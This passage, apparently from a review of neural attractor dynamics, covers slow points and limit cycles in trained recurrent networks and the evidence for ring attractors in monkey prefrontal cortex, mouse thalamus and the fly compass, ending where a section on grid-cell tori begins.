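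Sussillo and Barak also trained a 1,000-unit network to remember the settings of three independent switches. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of settings. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction. Weakening an input pulse brought the network's state closer to one of these saddles before it switched. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which would not happen in a network designed to store eight patterns.

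A continuous memory may have few true fixed points, or none, so the search also has to find slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. Another two-variable example shows how long a slow point can delay the state:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2 - \left(x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a\right), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2$$

If $a$ is slightly above zero, there is no fixed point nearby, but $q$ has a minimum where the speed is only $a/\sqrt2$. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2, so a state converges quickly along one direction and moves slowly along the other, taking about $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ time constants to pass the minimum. With $a$ = 0.0001 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds, this takes 6.3 seconds, twice as long as the usual delay in the vibration task.

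Sussillo and Barak found many slow points in a 100-unit network that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. The pulses came at random times and could have any height within a range, so the network had to hold two continuous values. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet. At each point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the rest were negative, as in a plane attractor. But only two points on the sheet were true fixed points, and one was a saddle. With a time constant of one second, states drifted slowly along the sheet over 1,000 seconds. A normal trial took about 30 seconds, too short for this drift to matter much.

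How slowly the state must move depends on the length of the trial. At $q = 10^{-4}$, its speed is 0.014 units per second, so it would move 0.42 units in 30 seconds, which is noticeable on a sheet only a few units across. At $q = 10^{-7}$, it would move 0.013 units in the same time. Sussillo and Barak note that few realistic tasks need infinite memory or precision, and that noise may hide the difference between a fixed point and a very slow one.

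The search has to keep the input constant because fixed points depend on the input. Those found during the first vibration may disappear when it ends. The search can also miss points far from its starting states. But the equations of an artificial network are known, so anyone can calculate $q$ between two slow points to check whether the activity is slow all the way along, which is not possible with recordings from a brain.

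### Three models compared with prefrontal recordings

Barak, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *From fixed points to chaos*, compared three models of the vibration task with recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The first was a designed line attractor. The second was a network with random connections and chaotic activity, in which they trained only the readout, which Drover describes as a linear sum over the neurons. The third also began with random connections, but training changed its internal connections as well as its readout.

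The random network can remember the first vibration, which is surprising given how its activity behaves without input. Modellers usually draw its weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$. In a large network of tanh units without input, activity dies out if $g$ is below 1 and becomes chaotic if $g$ is above 1, so that nearby states move apart. Vibrations of 14 Hz and 30 Hz push the activity onto different paths. No fixed point holds either path in place, but if there is little noise, each path is much the same on every trial. The readout only has to separate "yes" from "no" after the second vibration, so every neuron's tuning can change several times before then.

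A line attractor accounts for the recorded neurons that keep their tuning to $f_1$ throughout the delay, but not for the larger number whose tuning changes. A random network easily produces changing tuning, but its neurons would keep the same tuning for three seconds only by chance.

Barak and colleagues found that the random network did surprisingly well at the task and at matching certain features of the data. The network with trained internal connections matched the data better, but none of the three models matched every feature. Barak and colleagues suggested that prefrontal networks may start out random with respect to a new task and at first rely on changes in the readout. With more training, the network's internal connections would become more structured, and more neurons would develop steady tuning. Recordings made while monkeys are still learning could test this.

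A mixture of steady and changing neurons is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism, because a line attractor with an added time signal and a random network with structure added by training can both produce roughly the right mixture. The cumulative dimensionality that Cueva and colleagues later measured distinguishes the models better. It is evidence against a purely random network, but not against fixed points, which their own trained RNN used.

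Researchers can also test their inference methods on networks whose mechanism is known. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* provides simulated recordings from such trained networks, along with ways to score the models that researchers fit to them. One of these networks begins close to chaos and reports whether two binary cues, separated by a delay, are the same. Its trajectories diverge after a small disturbance, but it still gives the correct answer. Clear signs of chaos in a recording therefore would not show that the circuit had failed to remember.

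### What the inputs already determine

Pellegrino and Chadwick proved that when $m$ numbers specify a network's input history, the network's states occupy at most $m+1$ dimensions, whether or not the network has been trained.

The proof treats the $m$ numbers and the time as extra variables of the network. Call the numbers $\kappa$ and the time $t$. The enlarged system is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F\big(x, u_\kappa(t)\big), \qquad \frac{dt}{dt} = 1, \qquad \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = 0$$

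It receives no outside input, so its starting point determines its later values. Since $x$ always starts at the same place, $\kappa$ and $t$ together determine the state, and at any given time $\kappa$ alone determines it. If the starting state can vary along $k$ dimensions, the limit rises by $k$.

The number $m$ can differ from the number of input channels. An angle given to the network as its cosine and sine uses two channels but has $m = 1$. Morse code uses one channel, but its $m$ is infinite because no finite list of numbers can specify every possible message.

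The theorem applies to all three of Barak and colleagues' models if they have no noise and a fixed starting state. Only $f_1$ differs between trials during the delay, so at each moment the possible states form a curve in both the line attractor and the random network. Chaos may stretch this curve and fold it through many directions, raising its embedding dimension, but its intrinsic dimension remains 1.

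Finding a curve is therefore not evidence of an attractor. Take a single unit with a leak and no feedback. After an input of height $u$ that lasts for a time $T$, its activation is

$$x(t) = u\left(1-e^{-T/\tau}\right)e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $t$ is the time since the input ended. At every moment, the values for different $u$ lie on a line, but the line is shrinking to a point and the memory is disappearing. A steady input can be just as misleading. If $u$ stays on, the unit settles at $x = u$, so there is a whole line of fixed points, one for each input. Pellegrino and Chadwick make the same point about a decision network whose fixed points form a plane. They do not call it a plane attractor, because the state would not stay on the plane without the inputs.

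Low-dimensional states are more informative when the network is noisy. The theorem still holds if the noise is identical on every trial, but noise that varies freely has infinitely many dimensions and could scatter the states throughout state space. If the states stay close to a curve despite such noise, something is pulling them back, and in a memory network that may well be an attractor.

To see whether a network is keeping a value, Pellegrino and Chadwick calculate how its state would change if the input had been slightly different. For the first frequency this is the vector $a_1 = \partial x/\partial f_1$. During the delay it obeys

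$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = J(x)\,a_1$$

Here $J$ is the same matrix of derivatives that Sussillo and Barak use at slow points, but evaluated at the network's current state. Once activity has settled on an ideal line attractor, $a_1$ stays constant. In the leaky unit, $a_1$ decays along with the activation. The calculation does not need a fixed point, so it also works for networks whose activity never settles.

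### A trained network that subtracts late

Pellegrino and Chadwick applied this method to a 100-unit network trained on a version of the vibration task. The network received two pulses, each with a height between 0.5 and 1, through the same input weights and had to report which was larger. The main delay came after the second pulse, whereas in the monkeys' task it came between the two vibrations. In units of the network's time constant, each pulse lasted 0.5 and the gap between them lasted 1. The network then had to keep its output at zero for another 2 units before the response period.

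They measured the intrinsic dimension from $a_1$ and the corresponding vector $a_2$ for the second pulse. The dot products of these vectors form a matrix:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} a_1\cdot a_1 & a_1\cdot a_2 \\ a_2\cdot a_1 & a_2\cdot a_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing the sum of its eigenvalues by the largest gives a dimension between 1 and 2. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equally long and at right angles, the eigenvalues are equal and the result is 2. If the vectors point in exactly opposite directions, one eigenvalue is zero and the result is 1.

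The dimension rose during the delay as $a_1$ and $a_2$ became roughly equal in length and perpendicular. The network was therefore storing both pulse heights, even though they had come in along a single direction. By the response period, $a_1$ and $a_2$ pointed in opposite directions and the dimension had fallen to 1. Raising the first pulse then had the same effect as lowering the second, as expected if the state depended only on their difference. The states did not collapse further to two separate points, although two points would have been enough to represent the two possible answers. It seems that the network computed the difference and the readout converted it into a choice.

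The extra dimension in the expansion represents the second value, so remembering one frequency does not take two dimensions. Before the second pulse arrives, $a_2$ is zero, and the states at any moment can form at most a curve. In Machens and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, the second vibration immediately pushes the state towards one answer, so the circuit never holds both values. The monkeys' prefrontal neurons also begin to reflect the choice soon after $f_2$ begins. The fifth monkey, which had to wait three seconds before responding, would be the closest comparison to the trained network.

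The network is a poor guide to how monkeys remember $f_1$ until the second vibration, because its gap lasts only one time constant, and even a unit without feedback can hold a value that long. At 100 milliseconds per time constant, the monkeys' three-second delay lasts 30 time constants.

### When categories are enough

Training a network to compare two values does not force it to remember the first one exactly. Suppose that both values come independently from the same range, with every value equally likely, and that the network remembers only which of $k$ equal intervals the first value fell in. It makes mistakes only when the second value falls in the same interval, which happens on a fraction $1/k$ of trials. On those trials its best guess is wrong a quarter of the time, so its overall error rate is

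$$\frac{1}{4k}$$

A network that remembers the first value only as high or low answers correctly on 87.5 per cent of trials, and one that uses eight categories answers correctly on 96.9 per cent. During training, each additional category improves performance less than the one before, so a high score is not evidence that the network stores a continuous value. Including more pairs of nearly equal values would make precise memory more useful.

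Chinoy, Tanwar and Buonomano found something close to a two-category memory in an RNN trained to compare two time intervals. Activity during the delay mostly distinguished short intervals from long ones. Some units encoded the first interval during the delay, but units generally carried more information about its exact length while it was being presented. The same network timed, remembered and compared the intervals, without a separate memory module.

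### Slow points and cycles in 35,000 networks

The mechanism also depends on details of the task and training that modellers rarely discuss. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to remember which of two cues they received and respond after a delay. The results show that networks can bridge the same delay in different ways. Because the remembered cues are discrete, the results are not evidence about how a network stores a continuous value.

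Some networks formed a manifold of slow points, and others formed a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state keeps travelling around, although nothing in the task repeats. Kurtkaya and colleagues could plot the whole flow of activity in simpler networks of rank 2, trained only to wait and then respond. In these networks, the state moved slowly along the slow points towards the response region, so its position tracked elapsed time. In a parametric memory, position along a slow manifold would represent the remembered value, so finding such a manifold does not by itself show whether it encodes time or a remembered value.

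Longer delays and higher learning rates favoured limit cycles. In one rank-2 network, training first produced a line of slow points, which then curved and finally became a cycle. Kurtkaya and colleagues explain this with two small models, each with one adjustable parameter $r$. The slow-point model is $dx/dt = x^2 + r$, which takes a time of about $\pi/\sqrt{r}$ to get past its slowest point. The cycle model completes half a turn in $1/(2r)$. If $T$ is the delay that each produces, then changing $r$ by a small amount $\Delta r$ changes the delay by

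$$\frac{T^3}{2\pi^2}\,\Delta r \;\;\text{(slow point)}, \qquad 2T^2\,\Delta r \;\;\text{(cycle)}$$

Doubling the delay therefore makes the slow-point model eight times as sensitive to an error in $r$, and the cycle model four times as sensitive. According to their analysis, doubling a long delay also reduces the highest usable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for cycles. Above that rate, each training step overshoots and the network never learns the task.

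The full networks behaved much as the small models predicted. With short delays and low learning rates, many developed slow points, but they developed only limit cycles when they also had to return their output to zero after responding. Experimenters might add a short wait at the end of a trial for practical reasons, without expecting it to change how an animal remembers. Kurtkaya and colleagues warn against treating the mechanism found in one version of a task as fundamental.

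A limit cycle could in principle store a continuous value in its phase. A small shift in phase neither grows nor fades, so the states for two remembered values could stay a fixed phase apart as they move around the cycle. Every limit cycle has this property, so the weights need no fine-tuning. But reading out the value would require knowing how much time had passed, and noise would make the phase diffuse, as it does the position of a bump on a ring. The networks in this study had only two cues to remember, so their training did not require them to use phase this way.

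Slow points and limit cycles can produce the same sequence of firing during a trial. Afterwards, a network with a limit cycle repeats the sequence, while one with slow points settles into steady activity, so running the simulation for longer is enough to tell them apart in an artificial network. Kurtkaya and colleagues point out that an animal's effective connections may change as soon as the trial ends, so longer recordings might not distinguish the two.

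## Evidence for ring attractors in brains, 2014 to 2026

Ring attractor theory makes five predictions that can be tested in brain recordings. Each predicted result could also arise without a ring attractor.

| Prediction | How experimenters test it | What else could produce the result |
|---|---|---|
| The activity forms a ring in state space | Look for a single loop in the recorded states | An input that itself varies around a circle |
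| Activity returns to the ring after a push | Disturb the neurons, or follow states that leave the ring by chance | A steady input that holds the activity in place |
| The state drifts along the ring | Compare the activity, or the animal's errors, at different delays | Other kinds of noisy memory |
| The activity persists without input | Record in darkness or during sleep | Input from another brain area, or slow currents inside the cells |
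| Neurons with similar preferences excite each other, and inhibition spreads widely | Trace the synapses, or infer them from correlations | For correlations, an input that the neurons share |

Most of the tests come from the monkey prefrontal cortex and from head-direction circuits, which do different things. When a monkey remembers a location, its prefrontal cortex has to hold one angle until the monkey moves its eyes, so the bump of activity should not move. A head-direction circuit also holds an angle, but turns of the head and the sight of landmarks continually update it. Its bump has to move easily, and by the same amount for the same turn whatever the starting angle. Finding a ring in the fly's head-direction circuit therefore does not show that monkeys use one to remember locations, and failing to find one in the prefrontal cortex would not be evidence against the fly's.

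### Drift and errors in remembered locations

The delay activity that Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic reported in 1989 is broadly consistent with a ring attractor, and their monkeys' eye movements became less accurate as the delay lengthened. But eight separate activity patterns, rather than a continuous ring, could have produced the same average firing rates, and some unrelated process could have caused the growing errors.

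In *Bump attractor dynamics in prefrontal cortex explains behavioral precision*, Wimmer, Nykamp and colleagues (2014) analysed recordings from two monkeys that remembered one of eight locations for three seconds. They concentrated on 204 neurons whose delay activity depended on the location, and looked for a link between firing and errors. If the bump drifts and the monkey looks to wherever it ends up, firing late in the delay should predict the error of each eye movement.

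For each cue, they separated the trials in which the eyes landed clockwise of the average from those in which they landed counterclockwise. They then calculated a tuning curve for each group. When the bump drifts clockwise, the neurons end the delay firing as if the cue had been further clockwise, so the tuning curve from those trials shifts counterclockwise. In the last second of the delay, the two sets of curves were 4.4 ± 2.9 degrees apart in the predicted direction, while the eye movements were 7 degrees apart.

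They also correlated each neuron's firing rate with the error on the same trial, counting errors towards the neuron's preferred location as positive. They used cues one or two positions away from that location, where a small shift of the bump changes the firing rate most. The correlation was 0.22 in one example neuron but much weaker on average. It averaged 0.029 ± 0.016 in the last second across the 101 neurons that remained after they excluded those whose firing rose during the delay, which might have been preparing the eye movement. A weak correlation is not surprising in single neurons. At the average rate of 9 spikes per second, and with the variability Wimmer and colleagues measured, the count in one second varies by about 3 spikes, which hides most of the effect of a small drift.

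The timing of the correlation is better evidence for drift than its size. The correlation grew during the delay, whereas an error made while the monkey was looking at the cue would have produced a correlation from the start. It also appeared earlier for cues next to a neuron's preferred location than for cues two positions away, as expected if the bump takes time to reach more distant neurons. The 523 neurons without clear tuning showed no correlation with the errors.

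Ben-Yishai and colleagues predicted in 1995 that a wandering bump would make neurons on its opposite flanks negatively correlated. Wimmer and colleagues found this negative correlation at the end of the delay, but had only ten suitable pairs of neurons. The correlation in their example pair was −0.25.

They compared three simulated networks: a ring attractor, a network with eight separate stable patterns, and a network in which a slow current inside each cell kept a fading trace of the cue. They adjusted all three to make similar errors, then analysed simulated data sets as large as the real one. Only the ring attractor reproduced the findings. In the other two, the errors came mostly from independent noise in single cells, so the firing of any one neuron did not predict them. Noise can also push a network from one stable pattern to the next, but the eye movements would then land in separate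 clusters, and the monkeys' eye movements did not. A chain of very closely spaced patterns, like that of Koulakov and colleagues, would still fit the data.

These results support drift along a ring. The neurons' preferred locations and the strength of their tuning also stayed steady through the delay, as expected if the ring does not change shape. But the experiment did not disturb the activity, so it could not test whether the activity returns to the ring. It also could not rule out that input from other areas kept the prefrontal neurons firing.

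Drift does not require continuous firing either. *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory* (2020) points out that a memory held in synapses between bursts of firing would also drift, because each burst reads out a slightly blurred trace and may store it again in a slightly different place.

In *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory*, Panichello, DePasquale and colleagues (2019) analysed memory reports from people and monkeys and found that memories drift towards a few stable values, so the drift is not purely random. This pull biases the reports but limits the error caused by noise, and it is stronger when more items are in memory. A perfect ring has no favoured values, so these memories could lie on an approximate ring at best.

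### Estimating prefrontal connections from correlations

Nobody has mapped the connections of the primate prefrontal cortex in enough detail to look for a ring among them. Sigalas and Libedinsky (2025), in *Mixed recurrent connectivity in primate prefrontal cortex*, estimated them indirectly. Neurons that excite each other should fluctuate together from trial to trial, even when the remembered location is the same. They measured these shared fluctuations, called noise correlations, in three monkeys, using 132 neurons in the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, and 91 further forward in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

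Among pairs of neurons that preferred overlapping locations, 36 per cent in the frontal eye field and 10 per cent in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex had significant noise correlations. Only 3 of 90 pairs with one neuron in each area did. A fluctuation across the whole brain, such as a change in alertness, is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Sigalas and Libedinsky then built RNNs in which some units began with the connections of a ring attractor and the rest with random ones. They varied the share of ring units, trained the networks on the monkeys' task and compared them with the recordings. Networks that started with about 20 per cent ring units best matched the frontal eye field, and those that started with 7.5 per cent best matched the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Networks that started with none matched neither area. The two best networks also reproduced a difference between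 the areas in how stable the code was early in the delay, which Sigalas and Libedinsky had not used to select them.

If the lower estimate is right, a recording of 100 dorsolateral neurons would contain only seven or eight from the ring. This could explain why so many prefrontal neurons change their tuning while a few keep it. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the cortex contains a ring and that its other connections are random, and Sigalas and Libedinsky acknowledge that another kind of network might fit better. The percentages also describe the networks before training, and training changed all the weights.

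They suggest that having fewer ring neurons gives the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex a higher embedding dimension, but they did not measure that dimension. A smaller share of ring neurons does not guarantee a higher dimension, because a ring with narrow tuning can also have a high one.

### Two hemispheres that drift separately

If the prefrontal cortex holds locations on a ring, it may have one ring in each hemisphere. In *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands*, Tschiersch, Umakantha and colleagues (2026) recorded from both hemispheres at once in three monkeys, with an average of 139 units per session. The monkeys remembered locations for 1.5 to 3 seconds, and their errors grew with the delay.

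A decoder trained on the delay activity estimated the remembered location in each trial. The correlation between the decoder's error and the monkey's error rose by about 0.02 per second. This supports Wimmer and colleagues' account with many more simultaneously recorded neurons. Each hemisphere held locations from both sides of the visual field, although decoding was about 15 per cent better for the opposite side. Activity in the two hemispheres predicted the monkey's errors equally well.

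Tschiersch and colleagues then tested whether the hemispheres made the same errors. They randomly split the units in each hemisphere into two groups and trained a decoder on each group. The decoders' errors had a correlation of 0.05 between groups from the same hemisphere and 0.01 between groups from opposite hemispheres. Both values are small because each decoder adds its own errors. If these extra errors are independent and equally large everywhere, dividing the second correlation by the first removes their effect and gives a correlation of about 0.2 between the two hemispheres' memories. This correlation would be close to 1 for a single ring spanning both hemispheres and 0 for two unconnected rings. Small eye movements during the delay did not explain the shared errors.

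A model with two spiking ring networks reproduced these shared errors only if neurons with similar preferred locations excited each other across the hemispheres, though weak connections were enough. Storing the same location twice also improves accuracy, because averaging two independent errors of equal size reduces the typical error by 29 per cent. In the simulations, the error was 27 per cent smaller when both networks held the same location (3.91 degrees) than when each held a different one (5.37 degrees). The monkeys were also more accurate than usual when the decoders found a precise memory in both hemispheres, but not when they found it in only one.

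If two rings drifted almost independently, their joint states would gradually spread over part of a torus, even though the monkey is remembering only one location. A recording from one hemisphere would show one ring and miss the second slow direction.

One of the monkeys also tended to look too close to the previous trial's location, and this bias grew with the length of the delay. In the model, the bias arises because synapses that strengthened on the previous trial have not fully returned to baseline, which tilts the ring towards the old location. A ring that starts out flat may therefore be tilted on the next trial.

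### Head direction in mice, awake and asleep

The evidence that the population's states form a ring is clearer for head direction. In 2019, Chaudhuri, Gerçek, Pandey, Peyrache and Fiete analysed recordings from seven mice exploring an open space. The recordings came from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, a deep brain structure rich in head-direction cells. They used topological analysis, which detects holes in a cloud of points, and found that the recorded states formed a single loop.

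Chaudhuri and colleagues then fitted a curve to the loop and measured how far along it each state lay. This position closely matched the direction of the mouse's head, although they had used no information about the mouse's behaviour to calculate it. In one session, position along the loop accounted for about 94 per cent of the covariance between neurons, and they found no sign of a second variable above the noise. The mouse's position, direction and speed varied along at least five dimensions, so the activity was not one-dimensional merely because the behaviour was. The ring twists so much that PCA often failed to reveal it.

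In an awake mouse, sights and movements could be imposing the ring on the thalamus. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore looked at REM sleep, when the animal is still and has no landmarks. The ring was almost identical to the one seen during waking, and the states were not concentrated at particular directions. When the activity left the ring, it tended to flow back, while shifts along the ring cancelled out on average.

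The sleep recordings are good evidence that the brain can produce the ring without external cues. They cannot show whether the thalamus produces it alone or needs loops through other areas. The return to the ring is weaker evidence of an attractor than the response to an experimental perturbation would be, because a random error in estimating the firing rates can make a state seem to lie off the ring, and the next estimate will usually be closer to it.

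During REM sleep, the bump also drifted much too fast to serve as a memory. In the mouse that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe in most detail, the variance of its position grew by 1.1 square radians per second, for a typical error of 60 degrees after one second, about eight times as large as in the spiking ring for remembered locations. The bumps in the mice drifted 20 to 50 times faster than independent noise in the neurons would produce in a matching network. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that the circuit was receiving fluctuating input of the kind that normally moves the bump when the animal turns its head. Such input would not help a circuit hold a memory during a delay.

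In non-REM sleep, the activity states of the same neurons formed a cone rather than a ring. Their intrinsic dimension was 2, with direction varying around the cone and the overall level of firing varying along it.

### Pushing the bump in flies

In fruit flies, experimenters can see the bump. The E-PG neurons, often called compass neurons, send their dendrites into a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, where each neuron covers one wedge. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) imaged these neurons in flies that were flying in place while a visual scene turned with their movements. A single bump of activity followed the fly's heading.

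Kim and colleagues then used light to excite compass neurons elsewhere in the structure. As an artificial bump grew there, the natural one faded away. When they switched the light off, the artificial bump settled at the natural height and either stayed there for several seconds or slowly drifted to other positions. After this direct perturbation, the activity returned to the ring at a new position, as a ring attractor requires.

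In darkness, the bump moved gradually to neighbouring neurons, which is evidence against two simpler mechanisms. Competing neurons with no order among them could also allow only one winner, but noise would make the bump jump to random places. A slow current inside the excited cells could keep them active, but would not explain why the bump moves to other cells.

Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of ring model to find out how the neurons affect one another. One had the broad, cosine-shaped interactions of Ben-Yishai and colleagues' model, and the other had narrow excitation and uniform inhibition. In the cosine model, a small spot of input has to be stronger to make the bump jump halfway round the ring than a quarter of the way, while in the narrow model the distance makes no difference. When Kim and colleagues excited two small regions in turn, 90 or 180 degrees apart, they found no significant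 difference in the laser power needed, which favours narrow excitation. Electron microscopy has since shown wiring that fits a ring attractor, including neurons that connect back to the compass with a shift, much as in Zhang's 1996 scheme for turning the bump.

The fly therefore meets all five predictions to some degree. Vivek Jayaraman, whose laboratory did the work, called it "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017). However, in darkness the bump persisted but seldom followed the flies' attempts to turn, although it does follow turns in walking flies. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because holding the fly in place removes the signals from its halteres, small organs that sense rotation. The compass was holding a direction without updating it, which is closer to what the monkey's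 memory has to do, but Kim and colleagues tracked it for only a short time.

### A ring from six neurons

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, imaged the fly's compass as flies walked on a ball in darkness. While a fly stood still, the bump usually hardly moved, and it did not gather at particular directions. Theory had suggested that the fly's network, which has fewer distinct preferred directions than those of larger brains, would have only a few stable positions and that the bump would slide towards the nearest one.

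Noorman and colleagues then showed mathematically how a small network could achieve this. They used $N$ neurons with evenly spaced preferred directions, each silent below a threshold and linear above it. Every neuron receives the same constant input, and the connection between neurons $j$ and $k$ has strength

$$W_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\left[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k)\right]$$

Only a group of neighbouring neurons is active at any time. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is linear, so it can have a line attractor. Measure the angles $\theta_j$ from the middle of the active group. A small sideways shift of the bump changes the activations in proportion to $\sin\theta_j$, and the feedback returns that pattern multiplied by $\frac{J_E}{N}\sum\sin^2\theta_j$, where the sum covers the active neurons. The even inhibition $J_I$ has no effect because the sines add up to zero.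 The leak and the feedback cancel when

$$J_E = \frac{N}{\sum_{\text{active}}\sin^2\theta_j}$$

In a network of six neurons spaced 60 degrees apart, two active neurons lie 30 degrees on either side of the middle, so the sum is 0.5 and $J_E$ has to be 12. With three active neurons the sum is 1.5 and $J_E$ is 4, and with four the sum is 2.5 and $J_E$ is 2.4. Noorman and colleagues report these three values for a network of this size. A network of $N$ neurons has $N-3$ such values, so the smallest network of this type that works has four neurons.

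As the bump moves, a neuron at the front becomes active at the moment one at the back falls silent. The new set of active neurons is connected in the same way as the old one, so it also has a line attractor. Six of these short line attractors join end to end to form a ring. Each is exactly continuous, unlike the chain of separate stable states that Koulakov and colleagues proposed.

A large cosine ring can compensate for a small change in connection strength by adjusting the width of the bump. With six neurons, the active group can grow or shrink only by a whole neuron, so the conn strength has to be right. If $J_E$ is 1% too low, at 3.96 instead of 4, the bump is stable in only six directions. According to Noorman and colleagues' formula, it approaches the nearest one with a time constant of $\tau$ divided by the fractional error, the same relation that Koulakov and colleagues gave for the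 line attractor. With a $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds, the time constant is 10 seconds, and a bump that starts 20 degrees from a stable direction would move about 5 degrees towards it in three seconds.

For a given strength of excitation, tolerance of such errors and resistance to noise both grow in proportion to the number of neurons. The theory shows that a small brain could hold a continuous direction, but it is not evidence that the fly does so this way. Noorman and colleagues leave open whether the fly's circuit is finely tuned or avoids the problem some other way.

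### Networks trained on the fly's wiring

Electron microscopy lets modellers start from the fly's real connections. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, built networks from reconstructions of the compass circuit in four flies, using the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Each circuit had more than 400 neurons. Training adjusted how strongly each neuron or cell type acted on the others, as well as the connections for the cue and the readout. The networks received a heading for five time steps and then had to hold it.

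Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, and their errors after 40 steps were between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees. This delay is demanding because a unit without feedback loses three quarters of its activation in each step, which makes 40 steps equivalent to about 55 time constants. In 31 of the networks, the activity formed a ring and returned to the ring at least five times as fast as it moved along it.

A network can hold a heading without the fly's wiring. In a pilot study, networks with thoroughly shuffled connections also learned to hold one, although their states lay on a distorted loop instead of a round ring. An earlier study by Yad found that the real wiring held headings better than most random versions, but did not establish an advantage over versions in which each neuron kept its number of connections. The wiring is therefore compatible with a ring attractor, but a trained network's success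 is weak evidence that the wiring evolved to produce one.

The rings were also fragile. Strengthening or weakening all the weights by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When Yad and Nabila moved the trained settings from one fly's wiring to another's without further training, the typical error was between 82 and 92 degrees, about the same as the 90 degrees expected from guessing.

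Different reconstructions of the same fly also caused failures. Yad and Nabila had two sets of synapses for one fly, identified by different computer programs. On their main measure, the two sets differed about 80 per cent as much as the two most similar flies did. For another fly, restoring weak connections that one version had filtered out raised the error to between 13 and 74 degrees. A network's failure on new wiring cannot show that two flies' compasses work differently, because reconstruction errors could have the same effect.

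Adding noise during training made the networks sturdier but less precise. At a medium noise level, the typical error on a network's own wiring rose from 0.6 to 11.7 degrees, while the error after weakening all the weights by 5 per cent fell from 67 to 25 degrees. Retuning about 30 settings, one for each cell type, fixed most of the failures caused by filtering. Retuning helped much less when the synapses came from a different program or the wiring from a different fly. Real flies may keep their compasses tuned by a continuing process that these networks lack.

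Yad and Nabila also analysed imaging data from 15 flies and found that the bump gradually lost its alignment with the fly's heading. Over 40 seconds, the mean squared change in alignment was about eight times as large in darkness as with a bright visual cue. But these recordings include turns, and a fly that misjudges how far it has turned will move its bump to the wrong place even if the ring is perfect. When they looked only at periods without turning, the extra drift in darkness was too small to establish with nine flies.

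## Evidence for a torus in grid cells, 2021 to 2025

The best evidence for a two-dimensional attractor comes from grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that helps rats and mice keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires at many places on the floor, which form a regular triangular pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules. *Hexagons all the way down* explains that the patterns of cells in one module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position.

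When a rat walks exactly one grid spacing along an axis of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its starting firing rate, so the population returns to the same point in state space. The same happens along a second axis, at 60 degrees to the first. The floor therefore divides into identical diamond-shaped tiles, and opposite sides of a tile correspond to the same population states. Joining both pairs of opposite sides gives a torus. The floor itself does not wrap around, so the torus comes from the repetition in the code.

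A common idealisation writes the firing rate of cell $i$ at position $\mathbf x$ as a sum of three waves, leaving out a constant:

$$r_i(\mathbf x)=\sum_{a=1}^{3}\cos(\mathbf k_a\cdot\mathbf x-\phi_a^i)$$

The vectors $\mathbf k_a$ point in directions 60 degrees apart, and the phases $\phi_a^i$ set the position of the cell's pattern. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* uses a formula of this kind to show that each wave traces a ring in its own pair of directions in state space. If the phases are evenly spread and the rat visits every part of a tile equally often, the six directions have equal variance and the participation ratio is 6. The intrinsic dimension is only 2, because any two of the three ring angles determine the third.

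### What an attractor model requires

In *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) arranged model neurons on a square sheet. Each neuron inhibits a ring of neurons around it, and all receive steady excitation. If the inhibition is strong enough, uniform activity is unstable and breaks up into a triangular pattern of bumps. Burak and Fiete also connected opposite edges of the sheet, so the pattern has a torus of stable positions, like the bump in the network for two remembered angles.

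To track the rat, the pattern has to slide in proportion to the rat's movement. Each neuron therefore has a preferred direction of travel, and its outgoing connections are shifted slightly in that direction, much as in Zhang's model of head direction. When the rat stands still, the pushes in different directions cancel. When it runs north, neurons that prefer north receive more input, and the pattern slides in the direction of their shifted connections. A noiseless network of 128 by 128 neurons tracked a real rat's path for about 20 minutes and 260 metres with an error of less than 15 centimetres, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 centimetres.

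The network needs much more careful tuning when its edges are unconnected. In one version, the pattern rotated, and it stuck in place whenever the rat moved slower than about 10 centimetres per second. Irregular connection strengths can also make the pattern stick, so this model has the fine-tuning problem of other continuous attractors.

Burak and Fiete treat path tracking as a memory plus a mechanism for updating it. They tested the memory by removing the velocity input and letting the neurons fire at random around their average rates. The pattern diffused, with a mean squared displacement, measured in neurons on the sheet, of about

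$$\frac{2500}{N}\,t$$

after $t$ seconds in a network of $N$ neurons. With 10,000 neurons, it takes about 400 seconds to drift by half the distance between bumps.

The firing fields of grid cells should keep their positions relative to one another even when the whole pattern drifts away from the rat's true location. If each cell generated its own grid independently, the grids would drift apart. The prediction does not depend on where the cells lie in the brain, because moving them without changing their connections would leave the network's dynamics the same.

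### How to read a barcode

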